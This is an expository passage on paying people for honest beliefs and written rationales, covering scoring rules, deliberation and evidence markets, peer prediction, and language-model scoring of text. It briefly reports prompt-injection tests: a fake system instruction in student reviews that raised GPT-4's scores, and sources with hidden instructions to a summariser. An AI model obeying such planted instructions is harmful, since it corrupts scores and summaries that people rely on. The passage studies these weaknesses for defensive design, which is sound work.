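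Another difficulty is that the theorem sets the multiplier β by the improvement a reporter in a given position can expect before seeing any evidence, but reporters decide whether to write after seeing it. Reporter 2 knows that their evidence will only move the supervisor from 0.77 to 0.73. With a multiplier of $270, that earns about a dollar on average, so they would rather stay silent than do $20 worth of writing. A multiplier of about $5,250 would cover the cost, but Reporter 2 would then risk losing $262 if the programme worked, or gain $787 if it failed, for an average payment of only $20. Whatever multiplier the city chooses, some reporters will have evidence that moves the probability too little to be worth writing up.

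This silence often does little harm, because it hides only small changes. But someone who held two strong new items pointing in opposite directions would also stay silent. A later reporter who held only one of them would then move the supervisor's belief too far.

### The right total with the wrong reasons

The theorem gives a weaker guarantee for rationales than for beliefs. Reporters expect to lose money if they misstate their probability, so honesty about beliefs is strictly best. But they lose nothing by giving false reasons for the right probability, so the equilibrium is only weakly truthful for rationales.

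Suppose Reporter 1 correctly reports 0.77, or log odds of 1.2, but leaves out the payroll records and claims that the whole 1.2 comes from the employer interviews and is information nobody else has. The interviews are really worth 0.4. The supervisor still moves to 0.77, so Reporter 1 is paid the same as with an honest rationale.

Reporter 2, who also has the payroll records, now sees no overlap, so they count the records a second time and report 0.86 instead of 0.73. Their expected payment, calculated with the correct probability, falls from 0.004β to −0.051β. The supervisor's expected score for that announcement falls from 0.111 to 0.056.

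The payments leave Reporter 1 indifferent about doing this, so a small outside motive is enough. For example, Reporter 1 may have promised to keep the payroll records confidential, or may want a rival to lose money.

The temptation would be stronger if Reporter 1 could report again, perhaps under another name. After reading Reporter 2's rationale, Reporter 1 could reveal the overlap, move the supervisor's belief from 0.86 back to 0.73, and expect to earn another 0.055β for correcting an error they had caused. This can't happen in the model because each reporter reports only once.

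Srinivasan and colleagues suggest fixing this by also paying each reporter an amount that depends on the supervisor's later scores. A false rationale makes later totals less accurate, so it would reduce its author's pay. Suppose the city applies a multiplier of $100 to Reporter 1's own update and adds $10 times the supervisor's next log score. Hiding the payroll records would then cost Reporter 1 about 55 cents on average.

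They describe the repair in a single sentence, without working out how large the extra payment should be or giving a full proof. A proof would have to cover the last reporter, whose rationale has no later readers. The deterrent also depends on how likely Reporter 1 thinks it is that somebody else has the payroll records, because hiding an item that nobody else has does no damage to later totals. The repair could also be expensive, because in a long sequence every earlier reporter would have a claim on each later improvement, and the city would pay for the same improvement many times. The city would also have to deny the extra payment to reporters who wrote nothing, or they could profit from later reporters' work.

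### Commitment, trust and checking

The supervisor has an incentive to break the promise. When a trusted reporter states 0.77 without giving reasons, the supervisor believes 0.77 and would expect to gain 0.152 by announcing it. If reporters expect the supervisor to do this, they will not write rationales. The city could make the promise credible with software that blocks any change to the public probability until the reporter submits a rationale. Later reporters could still see the bare report and take it into account. The next person to write a rationale would then collect the reward for that information, which gives the first reporter another reason to write one.

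Someone also has to decide what counts as a rationale. In the model, reporters either incur the full cost c or write nothing, but a real reporter could write "based on long experience" in a few seconds. The supervisor may not check rationales strictly. Reading them is free in the model, but if it took effort, a supervisor could skip it and copy each reporter's number, which is the best announcement in equilibrium anyway.

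The equilibrium also requires the supervisor to believe reporters, even when their reports are surprising. The supervisor has some reason to do so, because the log score penalizes exaggeration.

Mistrust causes a different problem. Suppose the supervisor moves only half as far in log odds as each reporter recommends. Reporter 1's pay depends on where the supervisor ends up, so Reporter 1 will claim 2.4 to get the supervisor to 1.2, and will then have to invent or inflate reasons until they add up to 2.4.

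The remaining safeguard is to check that the reasons fit the belief. Srinivasan and colleagues let the supervisor and the other reporters ignore any report whose rationale implies a different probability from the one stated, and the reporter who wrote it then earns nothing. In the model, this check requires only addition. Reporter 1's false account of the interviews passes because it adds up to 1.2.

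Written evidence does not come with an agreed number for how far it should shift a belief. A supervisor who knew the field might notice that employer interviews rarely justify a shift as large as 1.2, and so catch a lie that the model's check would miss. But the supervisor might also reject an honest reporter whose interviews were that informative, or who described them badly.

### Other ways to divide the work

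If city officials have time to read every rationale, they can take over the supervisor's job. They must then promise to announce what they really believe and to ignore reports without reasons, because no payment keeps the officials honest.

The mechanism can also run as a market in which the supervisor trades on each reporter's behalf. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that reporters could fund these trades themselves, which would let them choose how much risk to take. The supervisor would still decide what to buy, and would buy nothing for a reporter who gave no reasons.

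The proposal arranges large numbers of reporters in a tree. A hundred reporters could work in ten groups of ten, each with a local supervisor who passes one probability and one combined rationale to a supervisor at the top. The top supervisor ignores any group that sends no rationale. Proper scoring keeps the reported beliefs honest at each level, but the summaries can hide shared evidence. If two groups both rely on the payroll records and one summary doesn't mention them, the top supervisor will count the records twice. The proposal includes no estimate of how much information would be lost this way.

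A language model could also act as supervisor. It could read far more than a person, needs no payment, and could keep a running summary so that each new reporter has only one document to check. The city could instruct it to ignore reports without reasons, which would make the commitment easier to believe. Srinivasan and colleagues think this would also make it more practical to use a version of the mechanism that doesn't require an observed outcome. But the theorem assumes that the supervisor draws the correct conclusion from every report. If a model overreacted to some kinds of text, reporters would have to adjust what they wrote, just as Reporter 1 had to allow for the mistrustful supervisor.

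### Paying for the evidence itself

Reporter 2's evidence is useful to the city even though it hardly moves the probability. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, deal with this by paying for evidence separately. They also start from the market scoring rule, but their multiplier β falls as the quality of the evidence in the market rises. Each reporter receives

β_new × ln q_new - β_old × ln q_old,

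where q_old and q_new are the probabilities that the market gave to the actual outcome before and after the report. Log probabilities are negative, so lowering β brings the reporter's score closer to zero and increases the payment.

Suppose Reporter 2's evidence lowers β from $100 to $90. If Reporter 2 left the probability at 0.77, they would earn $2.63 if the programme worked and $14.63 if it failed. Reporters who dislike risk can therefore earn money from evidence without risking a loss. If Reporter 2 also moves the probability to 0.73, their expected payment is $6.20, of which only 38 cents is for the change in probability. The rest is the fall in β multiplied by the entropy of Reporter 2's belief. Entropy measures uncertainty and falls from 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 to zero at certainty, so for a given fall in β, reporters earn most for evidence when they are most uncertain. The city's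 total loss can't exceed the starting β times ln 2, or about $69 here.

When an outside event settles the question, Hossain and colleagues prove that submitting all of one's evidence is strictly optimal. Reporter 1 would now lose money by hiding the payroll records, which is the incentive the deliberation mechanism lacks. But the proof assumes that reporters get their evidence without effort or expense and can withhold items but not forge them. It also assumes that every additional item raises the measured quality, while the definition of the measure only requires that additional items never lower it. A reporter whose item leaves the measured quality unchanged gains nothing by submitting it.

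Hossain and colleagues also see an advantage in letting people report a belief alone, and they criticise the deliberation mechanism for not allowing this. Some people can't explain their judgement well, and others reach a different conclusion from evidence that is already public. The city would gain their judgement, but it would again be unable to tell what some of the probabilities had in common.

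In a less successful attempt, *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026), the aim was to give extra influence to traders who say what would change their minds. For example, a trader might say, "I believe the programme worked, but I would change my mind if the payroll records were wrong," which shows what the belief depends on. But such statements are easy to abuse, because a trader could promise to change their mind about a satellite launch if the Earth turned out to be flat, and never have to keep the promise. Even when the condition is sensible, nobody can check the trader's sincerity if the condition is never met.

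Brown and McCormick therefore concluded that a bonus should go only to traders who name a condition that the market considers likely but irrelevant, and who are then proved right that it is false and matters. But traders could also abuse this rule. A trader could invent a plainly false but relevant claim, buy enough of it to push up its price, name it as their condition and wait for the price to collapse. After several months' work, Brown and McCormick had found no design that achieved their aims without leaving serious ways to abuse it.

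Developers can train AI systems using a payment similar to the supervisor's update. In *First, Do No Harm* (2025), a language model learns to explain ethical mistakes to trainee counsellors. During training, a weaker model tries to find and classify the mistakes before and after reading the explanation, and the first model earns a reward if the weaker one improves. The explanation must not reveal the answer, because otherwise the model could earn its reward by stating the answer and explaining nothing. The supervisor's commitment serves the same purpose. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) addresses the related problem of getting an adviser to identify the simplest set of information that is enough to make the best decision.

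### Language models that exchange reasons

Two recent experiments tested whether language models forecast better after reading one another's reasons, though neither rewarded them for giving good reasons. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025), groups of three models forecast 202 questions, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and then revised their answers. When the three models came from different companies and had the same background information, their average log loss (the log score with its sign reversed) fell from 0.501 to 0.481. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve.

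Schneider and Schramm also gave each model in some groups different background information, to test whether reasons helped the models pool it. The improvement was about the same size, at 0.022, but too variable to be statistically significant. This is weak evidence about pooling, because the information had not made the models' independent forecasts significantly more accurate. The models also saw forecasts and reasons together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

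Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, came closer to the city's situation. For each of 250 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, they gave every model the same half of the documents and divided the rest among them. The models then exchanged written arguments citing particular documents, without seeing one another's probabilities. The average squared error of their combined forecasts was 13% lower than that of the best competing method. The team had tuned the system's final adjustment on the same questions, but with the same settings the system did 18% better on 231 questions from another collection.

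Most of the benefit of deliberation disappeared when every model had all the documents. This fits the overlap model, in which rationales add nothing when everyone has the same information. Varying the shared portion between 30% and 70% made no clear difference. When a model cited one of its private documents, the others received the full document, so they did not have to rely on its description.

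## How is written text turned into a score or a label?

Without a lottery, the city has no outcome for the training programme and must go back to comparing reports with one another. Rationales make this harder. Peer prediction worked for good and bad signs because there were only two possible reports and the city knew how often each combination occurred.

A 300-word report has no fixed list of possible answers. Two reporters who agree about everything will still use different words, so the city has never seen either text before and has no record of how often one accompanies the other. The usual methods for managing without known probabilities have the same problem. Comparing behaviour across many questions works only if the same answers recur, and the Bayesian Truth Serum would require reporters to make a prediction for every text a colleague might write, which they could not do. The city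 could ask for a rating out of ten instead, but it would then lose the reporters' reasons.

Recent methods use a language model to get from the text to the formula. To see how they differ, suppose that Reporters 1 and 2 have each written about the programme, and that their texts bear on three claims:

- More trainees had jobs a year after the course than before it.
- Employers would have hired most of them anyway.
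- The new jobs paid more than the old ones.

Both reporters support the claims about jobs and pay and reject the one about hiring.

### Predicting one report from another

*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the peer-prediction formula of 2005 but replaces the known probabilities with a language model's predictions. To score Reporter 1, the city gives the model Reporter 1's text and asks for a second report on the same programme. It then looks up the probability the model assigned to Reporter 2's actual text. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens and assign a probability to every possible next token. Reporter 1's score is the log probability of Reporter 2's whole text, which is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. The label is Reporter 2's report, which Reporter 1 did not help write.

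When two people write in similar styles, each one's report helps to predict the other's words even if they disagree. Lu and colleagues therefore have a model rewrite both reports in a standard format before scoring them. They also offer a rougher version for models whose token probabilities are not available. A model splits Reporter 2's text into separate judgments and rates each from -3, if Reporter 1's text strongly contradicts it, to 3, if Reporter 1's text strongly supports it. The score is the sum of the ratings. Reporter 1 might get 3 for the claim about jobs, 3 for pay and 2 for a less definite statement about hiring, for a total of 8. If Reporter 1 had written only that the programme "shows promise", the total might be 1.

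Vague reports can still earn some credit for stating the obvious. If a review of a machine-learning paper mentions a new algorithm, other reviews become more likely to contain words like "training". A second version of the mechanism reduces this credit by also showing the model a synopsis of the item, such as the paper's abstract. The model can already use the abstract to predict other reviews, so a review earns no credit for information anyone could get from it. A review can still earn credit for other easy observations, such as something the reviewer picked up by glancing at the introduction.

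The experiments used 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2020, a machine-learning conference, and nearly 200,000 Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. In both collections, deleting every other sentence of a review lowered the average score, and so did replacing the review with one of a different item. A baseline that used only numerical ratings detected the replacement much less clearly. For the conference papers, Lu and colleagues also replaced human reviews with reviews written by language models.

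| Author of the replacement | Average fall in score, without the abstract | Average fall in score, with the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4 | 2.9 | 5.4 |

Individual scores varied a great deal. When a GPT-4 review replaced a human one, the standard deviation of the change in score was 20.5 without the abstract and 14.7 with it. The changes roughly followed a bell curve, which implies that the GPT-4 review scored higher about 44% of the time without the abstract and 36% with it. Such scores may be good enough to reward people fairly over hundreds of reviews, but they are a poor basis for judging a single review. The test also relied on the assumption that people write better reviews than GPT-4. This was reasonable in 2024, but today's models are much stronger, and a score that is lower for machine-written text will be wrong whenever the machine's review is better.

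The theory requires the model's predictions to be close to the true probabilities for every possible report, and the reporters must know this. Honest, careful work is then an approximate equilibrium, in which a reporter could gain at most a small amount by misreporting. That amount grows with the model's error and the size of the payments. Suppose a careful report costs a reporter $20, a careless one costs nothing, and care improves the prediction of a colleague's text by 5 units of log probability. The city must pay at least $4 per unit to make care worthwhile. If the model's predictions are off by 0.01 units per word, the error over 300 words is 3 units, and a reporter might gain up to $12 by misreporting.

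### Set questions and a trusted text

The city could rely less on the model's predictions if it had a text it trusted. University instructors have such a text when students review one another's homework, because the instructor can review some of the same homework. *ElicitationGPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) turns the instructor's reviews into a questionnaire. A language model reads all of the instructor's reviews for an assignment and lists the points they make, such as whether the first step of a proof is correct. It records whether each review agrees or disagrees with each point, and the share that agree becomes the prior probability. It then reads a student's review in the same way, with "not mentioned" as a third option, and a proper scoring rule compares the student's answers with the instructor's answers for that piece of homework.

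Each point now has only three possible reports and a known probability, so the old formulas apply. Suppose auditors hired by the city studied several training programmes and concluded in 20% of cases that employers would have hired most of the trainees anyway. One rule that Wu and Hartline tested would score a report on this claim as follows.

| Reporter's text | Auditor agrees with the claim | Auditor disagrees |
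|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 1 | 0.375 |
| Disagrees | 0 | 0.625 |
| Does not mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A reporter who has not looked into the programme expects to earn 0.5 from any of the three. Agreeing, for example, earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. A reporter who knows what the auditor found does best by reporting it, and earns most when the finding is unusual.

If auditors are evenly divided on the other two claims, a correct answer to either earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Suppose the auditor of this programme confirms the rise in jobs, rejects the claim about hiring, and finds that pay did not rise. Reporter 1 then averages (1 + 0.625 + 0)/3 = 0.54. Reporter 1 would have averaged 0.71 by leaving pay out of the report, so a reporter who knew nothing about pay had no reason to guess.

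The label here is the auditor's text. Reporters don't help write it, choose the questions or set the prior, and they aren't compared with one another. But "truthful" now means saying what one expects the auditor to say. A reporter who has found something the auditor missed earns nothing for it if the point isn't on the list, and loses money if the point is on the list and the report contradicts the auditor.

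Wu and Hartline prove that honesty is optimal if the model reads every text correctly and reporters either know the answer to a question or know nothing about it. The result does not cover someone who is 70% sure. They also prove that, even when the model misreads reports, a student who has not opened the homework cannot expect to score higher than by writing "I don't know", even with a text designed to be misread, because the student has no idea which of the instructor's reviews will be the label.

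Wu and Hartline tested ElicitationGPT on three classes with 59 students in all. The most consistent version scored only the two topics with the most points. Its ranking of the students had correlations of 0.65, 0.63 and 0.59 with their overall course grades, compared with 0.55, 0.48 and 0.47 for the instructor's own scores of their reviews. In two of the classes, asking GPT-4 to score each review directly, by comparing it with the instructor's review, came closer to the instructor's scores than ElicitationGPT did. But direct scoring was easy to manipulate. When Wu and Hartline added a fake system instruction to the students' reviews asking for a slightly higher score, the average rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though they had warned GPT-4 about such tricks.

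Many scoring rules are proper, and some give as much weight to typos as to errors in a proof. In *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) choose among them using the instructor's scores for students' reviews. For each point, a rule has six numbers, one for each combination of the three possible reports and two possible answers. Their Aligned Scoring Rule uses the numbers that most closely match the instructor's scores while keeping the rule proper. In one assignment, the fitted rule depended strongly on what students said about correctness and hardly at all on what they said about clarity.

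On 516 reviews from two classes, the average squared error on a ten-point scale was 1.73, compared with 3.74 for giving every review the same score and 9.54 for the better of two ElicitationGPT rules. The correlation with the instructor's scores rose from 0.29 to 0.72. But there were only about 23 reviews per assignment, and a rule with six adjustable numbers for every point can fit many chance patterns in so little data. The city should also fit the rule to old reports, because otherwise a reporter's text could slightly affect the rule that sets their payment.

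Lu and colleagues state that the scoring remains proper as long as the model misreads a report no more than half the time. This condition looks too weak. Suppose a reporter knows that the auditor agrees with the claim about hiring, and the model mistakes agreement for disagreement 40% of the time. The reporter then earns 0.6 on average by reporting honestly. If the model also mistakes silence for agreement 40% of the time, the reporter earns more by staying silent (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7). The model's errors need to be small enough, or similar enough across the three answers, that no other answer scores higher on average than the true one.

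### Claim by claim, without a trusted text

When search engines write AI summaries of web pages that contradict one another, they have no instructor to consult. They also don't pay the pages' writers, but the writers benefit when their pages are included in the summary. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) uses inclusion as the reward in a method called Truthful Text Summarization.

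To score one source, a language model summarises all the other sources and splits the summary into claims. It then records whether each source supports, contradicts or does not address each claim. The source being scored earns points when its stances match those of the others, minus a correction for matches that would occur anyway. The system drops sources that score below a threshold and writes the final summary from the rest. To save time, it can randomly split the sources into two halves and judge each half on claims drawn from the other.

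Suppose the city takes its three claims from the other reports and compares Reporter 1 with Reporter 2.

| Claim | Reporter 1 | Reporter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| More trainees had jobs | Supports | Supports |
| Employers would have hired them anyway | Contradicts | Contradicts |
| The new jobs paid more | Supports | Supports |

The stances match on all three claims. For the correction, the city compares stances on different claims. It pairs Reporter 1's stance on hiring with Reporter 2's on pay, pay with jobs, and jobs with hiring. Only Reporter 1's stance on pay and Reporter 2's on jobs match, since both are "supports". Reporter 1's score is (3 - 1)/3 = 0.67.

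If Reporter 1 had supported every claim, their stances would have matched Reporter 2's twice on the same claim and twice across different claims, for a score of zero. Supporting every claim or opposing every claim always scores zero against a colleague who addresses every claim. But a score based on three claims is very noisy. If Reporter 1 had disagreed with Reporter 2 only about pay, the score would have been 0.67 with the pairing above and 0 with the opposite pairing.

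When two sources address every claim, the expected score is 2π(1 - π)η₁η₂, where π is the chance that a claim is true and η is a source's informativeness, meaning the share of true claims it supports minus the share of false claims it supports. If half the claims are true and both sources support 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones, η is 0.6 for each and the expected score is 0.18. A source that reversed a quarter of its stances would halve its informativeness and its expected score. Lying therefore lowers a source's expected score as long as the other sources are informative on average.

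The label consists of the other sources' stances. Each source is left out of both the claims it is judged on and the group it is compared with, but it does help write the claims used to judge other sources. The theory also assumes that sources don't copy one another, and Jiang and colleagues suggest removing near-duplicates before scoring.

The main experiments used about 1,100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries, and 1,299 from ClashEval, a test of how models handle conflicting evidence. A language model wrote seven sources for each question. Four were faithful to the reference answer, one was correct but very short, one was deceptive, and one combined a false answer with hidden instructions to the summarising model.

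| Method | Correct answers, Natural Questions | Correct answers, ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Summary of claims with majority support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Truthful Text Summarization | 72.3% | 77.1% |

The short source, which addressed fewer claims, was truthful but scored only 0.04 to 0.05 on average, about half as much as the longer truthful sources and below the 0.06 threshold. The theory treats silence as a fixed feature of a source, but authors who learned how the scoring worked would have a reason to cover every topic likely to come up.

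In another test, four sources contradicted every claim. A majority rule gave them scores of about 0.93 and led to correct answers on only 9.5% of questions. Truthful Text Summarization gave them scores of almost exactly zero and led to correct answers on 74.2%. But the truthful sources scored only about 0.03, because they were compared with so many useless ones. They would have failed the usual threshold, but passed because Jiang and colleagues used 0.01 in this test. So the right threshold depends on how good the other sources are, which isn't known in advance.

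The method has been tested on real web pages only in a small trial, with 43 questions and some added manipulation. Accuracy rose from 46.3% to 65.9%, or about eight more correct answers. The page with hidden instructions scored well below the truthful pages, but the deceptive page scored 0.047, almost as high as the lowest-scoring truthful page (0.049).

With a fixed threshold, the formal guarantee also needs far more claims than a summary contains. If a truthful source scores 0.10 on average and the threshold is 0.06, the proof's bound requires over 8,000 claims to keep the risk of wrongly excluding that source below 5%. The bound assumes worst-case variation, and real scores may vary much less. A different rule avoids the problem by including each source with a probability that rises linearly with its score. Honest reporting is then the best strategy with as few as three claims, provided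 that inclusion is valuable enough to justify the work.

None of this helps the lone expert in Waggoner and Chen's proof. If ten sources say one thing and one says the opposite, their stances give no reason to prefer the one. Jiang and colleagues accept this and suggest giving more weight to sources with a good reputation. A claim that only one source makes doesn't lower that source's score as long as it contradicts no other source, and it can appear in the summary if the source passes on its other claims. But it earns no points, so sources have no incentive to look for such claims.

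### Scoring without information

The correction for chance agreement removes the advantage of giving the same answer to every claim, but a lazy reporter can still exploit patterns in what reports usually say. Reports on training programmes, for example, may nearly always say that jobs and pay rose and that employers would not have hired the trainees otherwise. A reporter who has read no files could then write the same things in the usual language, match Reporter 2 on all three claims and score 0.67. Jiang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every claim is equally likely to be true. ElicitationGPT handles it better, because it has a separate prior for each point and the usual answers score no higher than saying nothing.

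Another solution is to check whether a text would fit a different programme just as well. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) develops such a score. A language model splits Reporter 2's text into statements, does the same with a report on an unrelated programme, and checks which of these statements Reporter 1's text supports. Support for Reporter 2's statements raises Reporter 1's score, and support for the unrelated ones lowers it. A specific finding such as "Payrolls show 140 of the 200 trainees in work" supports only Reporter 2's statements, while padding and fashionable phrases tend to support both sets equally, so they cancel out.

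This score estimates the mutual information between the two texts, meaning how much one reveals about the other. Rewriting or padding a text cannot raise its true mutual information with a colleague's text unless the author learns something new. A rewrite could still raise the estimate, by up to 2ε if the model's estimates can be off by ε in either direction. The worst errors may occur on the strange texts that a manipulator would write.

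Xu and colleagues compared this score with older ones on seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. To try to raise scores without adding information, they inserted meaningless sentences, polished the style or made opinions more positive, negative, cautious or extreme. They also made texts worse, for instance by deleting sentences, to see whether scores fell. The comparison included four language models that judged each text directly against a reference text, as well as GEM and TVD-MI. GEM measures how much a text raises the predicted probability of the reference, and TVD-MI is based on a model's judgment of whether two whole texts describe the same thing.

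| Method | Manipulations that raised the score (of 30) | Degradations that failed to lower it (of 37) |
|---|---|---|
| Language models as judges | 18 to 26 | 4 to 10 |
| GEM | 7 | 5 |
| TVD-MI | 0 | 15 |
| New score based on statements | 0 | 3 |

The two columns need to be read together because a score that never changed would pass every manipulation test. TVD-MI's zero is partly due to its insensitivity, while the new score resisted manipulation and still detected most of the damage. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 of the manipulation tests as a direct judge but none when it checked statements for the new score, so the choice of model does not explain the new score's resistance.

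Direct judges agreed better with human ratings, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.63 across four datasets, compared with 0.20 to 0.47 for the new score and 0.04 to 0.31 for the 2024 method of rating separate judgments. A city ranking reports that nobody had tried to manipulate would therefore do best with a direct judge. But if it paid reporters by the judge's score, they would have a reason to polish and pad their reports.

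The judges also tended to reward fluent answers based on very little information. On a set of medical questions, two of the stronger judges preferred such answers to the originals by more than one standard deviation. Some of these answers may have been better, since a good language model can often answer a medical question without sources.

All of these manipulations were fixed in advance. A determined reporter would try many wordings and keep the one that scored best, and training a language model on the score would have a similar effect. Xu and colleagues recommend testing against opponents who search for weaknesses in this way.

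Their theory also assumes that the reference text and the text being scored are independent, apart from being about the same thing, so Reporter 2 must write without having seen Reporter 1's report. If Reporter 2 reads that report first and picks up its claims or phrasing, even padding can end up in the label, and the limit of 2ε no longer applies.

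## By what routes can evidence reach the label that pays its author?

The label can come from a colleague who has not read the report or from other sources, some of which let the reporter's evidence affect it. The table lists five arrangements in order of how directly evidence can affect the label, from not at all to most directly.

| Source of the label | Who controls it | Distortion to expect |
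|---|---|---|
| An outside event | Nobody, as long as reporters cannot influence the event | Leaving out reasons that take work to write down |
| A peer who never sees the evidence | The peer | Moving the stated belief towards what everyone knows, and leaving out what the peer won't know |
| A later reporter who sees the evidence among much else | The later reporter, with some influence from everyone before | Exaggerating, or misdescribing what a belief rests on |
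| A tally of all submitted evidence | Everyone who submits evidence | Withholding unfavourable items and inventing favourable ones |
| A judge who reads the reporter's case | The judge, who may know little beyond what the reporter included | Any of the above, chosen for how well it persuades |

The deliberation mechanism belongs in the top row because its payments depend on the outcome, even though a supervisor reads every rationale. ElicitationGPT belongs in the second row, with the auditor as the peer. The evidence markets of Hossain and colleagues can use an outside event or, when there is none, a tally.

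### Useful and distorting influence

Evidence moving the label is not a problem in itself. Suppose the programme has a 0.5 chance of having worked, and each reporter sees one sign that is right 80% of the time. A reporter who sees a good sign puts that chance at 0.8. If a colleague reads this report and then also sees a good sign, the colleague's estimate rises to 0.94. If the colleague's sign is bad, the two signs cancel out and the estimate returns to 0.5.

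The reporter puts the chance that the colleague sees a good sign at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The colleague's expected belief is therefore 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.8, which equals the reporter's own belief. In their work on self-resolving markets, Srinivasan and colleagues note that the two are equal in general when the report is honest and the colleague believes it. The colleague also becomes better informed. Someone with one sign gives the right answer an average probability of 0.68, and someone with two gives it 0.76.

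A reporter may gain by choosing what the other reporter sees. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the first reporter's evidence leads to a belief of either 0.49 or 0.99, and the second reporter's evidence hardly matters. Suppose the first reporter believes 0.49. If she says so, the second reports about the same, and the first gets a log score of about -0.693. If she claims 0.99 instead, the second believes her and also reports about 0.99, which raises the first reporter's score to -0.055. The score is higher because it depends on how closely the two reports agree and on how near they are to certainty.

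This reporter exaggerated a belief, but a reporter can also exaggerate the weight of genuine evidence. Reporter 1's interviews with employers were worth 0.4 in log odds. Claiming they were worth 1.0 would raise Reporter 1's total from 1.2 to 1.8, and the probability from 0.77 to 0.86. A reader who can inspect the interviews might notice that they don't justify the claim.

Fabrication can have the same effect on the label but needs a different check. If Reporter 1 invented a second round of interviews worth 0.6, the total would again be 1.8. Reading the transcripts carefully might not reveal the invention, so the city would have to call the employers.

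Withholding is harder to detect because everything the reporter submits is genuine. Reporter 2 has the payroll records and the unfavourable figures from the neighbouring city, and could submit only the records. The city would learn about the figures only if somebody else had them or knew to ask.

In false attribution, a reporter states an honest probability but misstates what it is based on, as Reporter 1 did earlier by crediting everything to the interviews. Under the deliberation mechanism of Srinivasan and colleagues, that lie did not improve Reporter 1's score, because an outside event set the label. If Reporter 2's probability were the label, the lie would lead Reporter 2 to report 0.86 instead of 0.73, which would raise the log score for Reporter 1's report of 0.77 from -0.59 to -0.43.

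### Hiding the report

The simplest defence is to hide Reporter 1's report and evidence from the reference reporter, so none of these distortions can change the label. But hiding the report also changes what Reporter 1 wants to say.

Take the reporter who has seen a good sign and believes 0.8. The hidden colleague will believe 0.8 after a good sign and 0.2 after a bad one, so the reporter now expects the label to be

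0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.608.

If the city scores the reporter's probability directly against the colleague's, the best report is 0.608, with an expected log score of -0.670. An honest report of 0.8 scores -0.767, so the reporter would do better than honesty by ignoring the sign and reporting 0.5, which scores -0.693.

The colleague faces the same incentive. If the colleague reports 0.608 after a good sign and 0.392 after a bad one, the reporter's best answer falls to 0.539. If the colleague anticipates this too, the reporter's best answer falls to 0.514. Each step leaves 36% of the previous distance from 0.5. The process can stop only when both reporters give the same number whatever they have seen. This is again Waggoner and Chen's result, since the prior is all the two reporters know in common.

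*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) notes that someone who knows Maine is the US state closest to Africa may still answer Florida, because most people guess Florida.

Their example of essay grading shows that effort can suffer as well as honesty. In their model, graders who read an essay carefully judge its quality correctly 70% of the time, while judgments of style are right 90% of the time and judgments of length are always right. Two careful graders therefore agree about quality 58% of the time, while two who look only at style agree 82% of the time and two who measure length always agree. Paying graders for agreement would give the highest reward for measuring length, which is the least useful work.

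To counter this, Kong and Schoenebeck ask graders for their own judgment and, optionally, for what a less careful grader would say. They can then pay more for information that a quick look would not reveal. This assumes that experts can predict what less expert people think, which seems reasonable for both Maine and the essays. But to handle a single question, the payer must already know which kinds of information are superficial and which take more effort to find. The method also needs a second expert to confirm what the first one found.

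### Asking for the sign instead of the belief

Classical peer prediction also hides the reports from the reference reporter, but the reporter states only which sign they saw. When the reporter says "good", the city scores a forecast of 0.68 that the colleague also saw a good sign, and separately uses 0.8 as its own estimate that the programme worked. Both numbers are correct for someone who saw a good sign, so, as Miller and colleagues point out, the reporter has no reason to shade the report towards the prior.

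The calculations depend on the accuracy of the city's figures. Suppose the city starts from 0.5, but the reporters already think there is a 0.9 chance that the programme worked. One of them sees a bad sign, lowers this to 0.69, and thinks there is a 0.62 chance that a colleague saw a good sign. The city would forecast that chance as 0.32 if the reporter honestly answered "bad" and 0.68 if the reporter falsely answered "good". The false answer scores better because its forecast is much closer to what the reporter believes.

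With real evidence, the city would need such figures for every set of records or interviews a reporter might submit. The language-model predictions in the previous section are meant to supply them.

### Using a better informed reference

The pull towards the prior looks severe in theory, but people may not respond to it fully. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) found that people predicting other forecasters' answers were as accurate as people scored on real outcomes.

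Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes a version in which separate teams each try to guess what the others will say. If every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is a natural answer for them to converge on. This reasoning works best when the teams have much the same information. A team with a private document that contradicts the public evidence would be in the same position as the person who knows about Maine.

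A better informed reference reduces the problem. Srinivasan and colleagues consider running two prediction markets on the same question. Reporters see only the reports in their own market, and the city scores them against someone in the other. If that person has read many honest reports, their belief is likely to be close to the truth, so reporters have less reason to move their reports towards the prior. The table shows this for a reporter who believes 0.8 after one good sign, with reference beliefs that correctly combine different numbers of separate signs.

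| Signs behind the reference belief | Best report | Gain over an honest 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.608 | 0.097 |
| 3 | 0.698 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.743 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.785 | 0.001 |

The gain shrinks quickly but does not reach zero. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is strictly best once the reference has enough information. In this example, that can hold exactly only if the reporter must choose between 0.8 and 0.2, the two beliefs a sign could produce. A reporter who can name any number will still report one slightly different from their belief.

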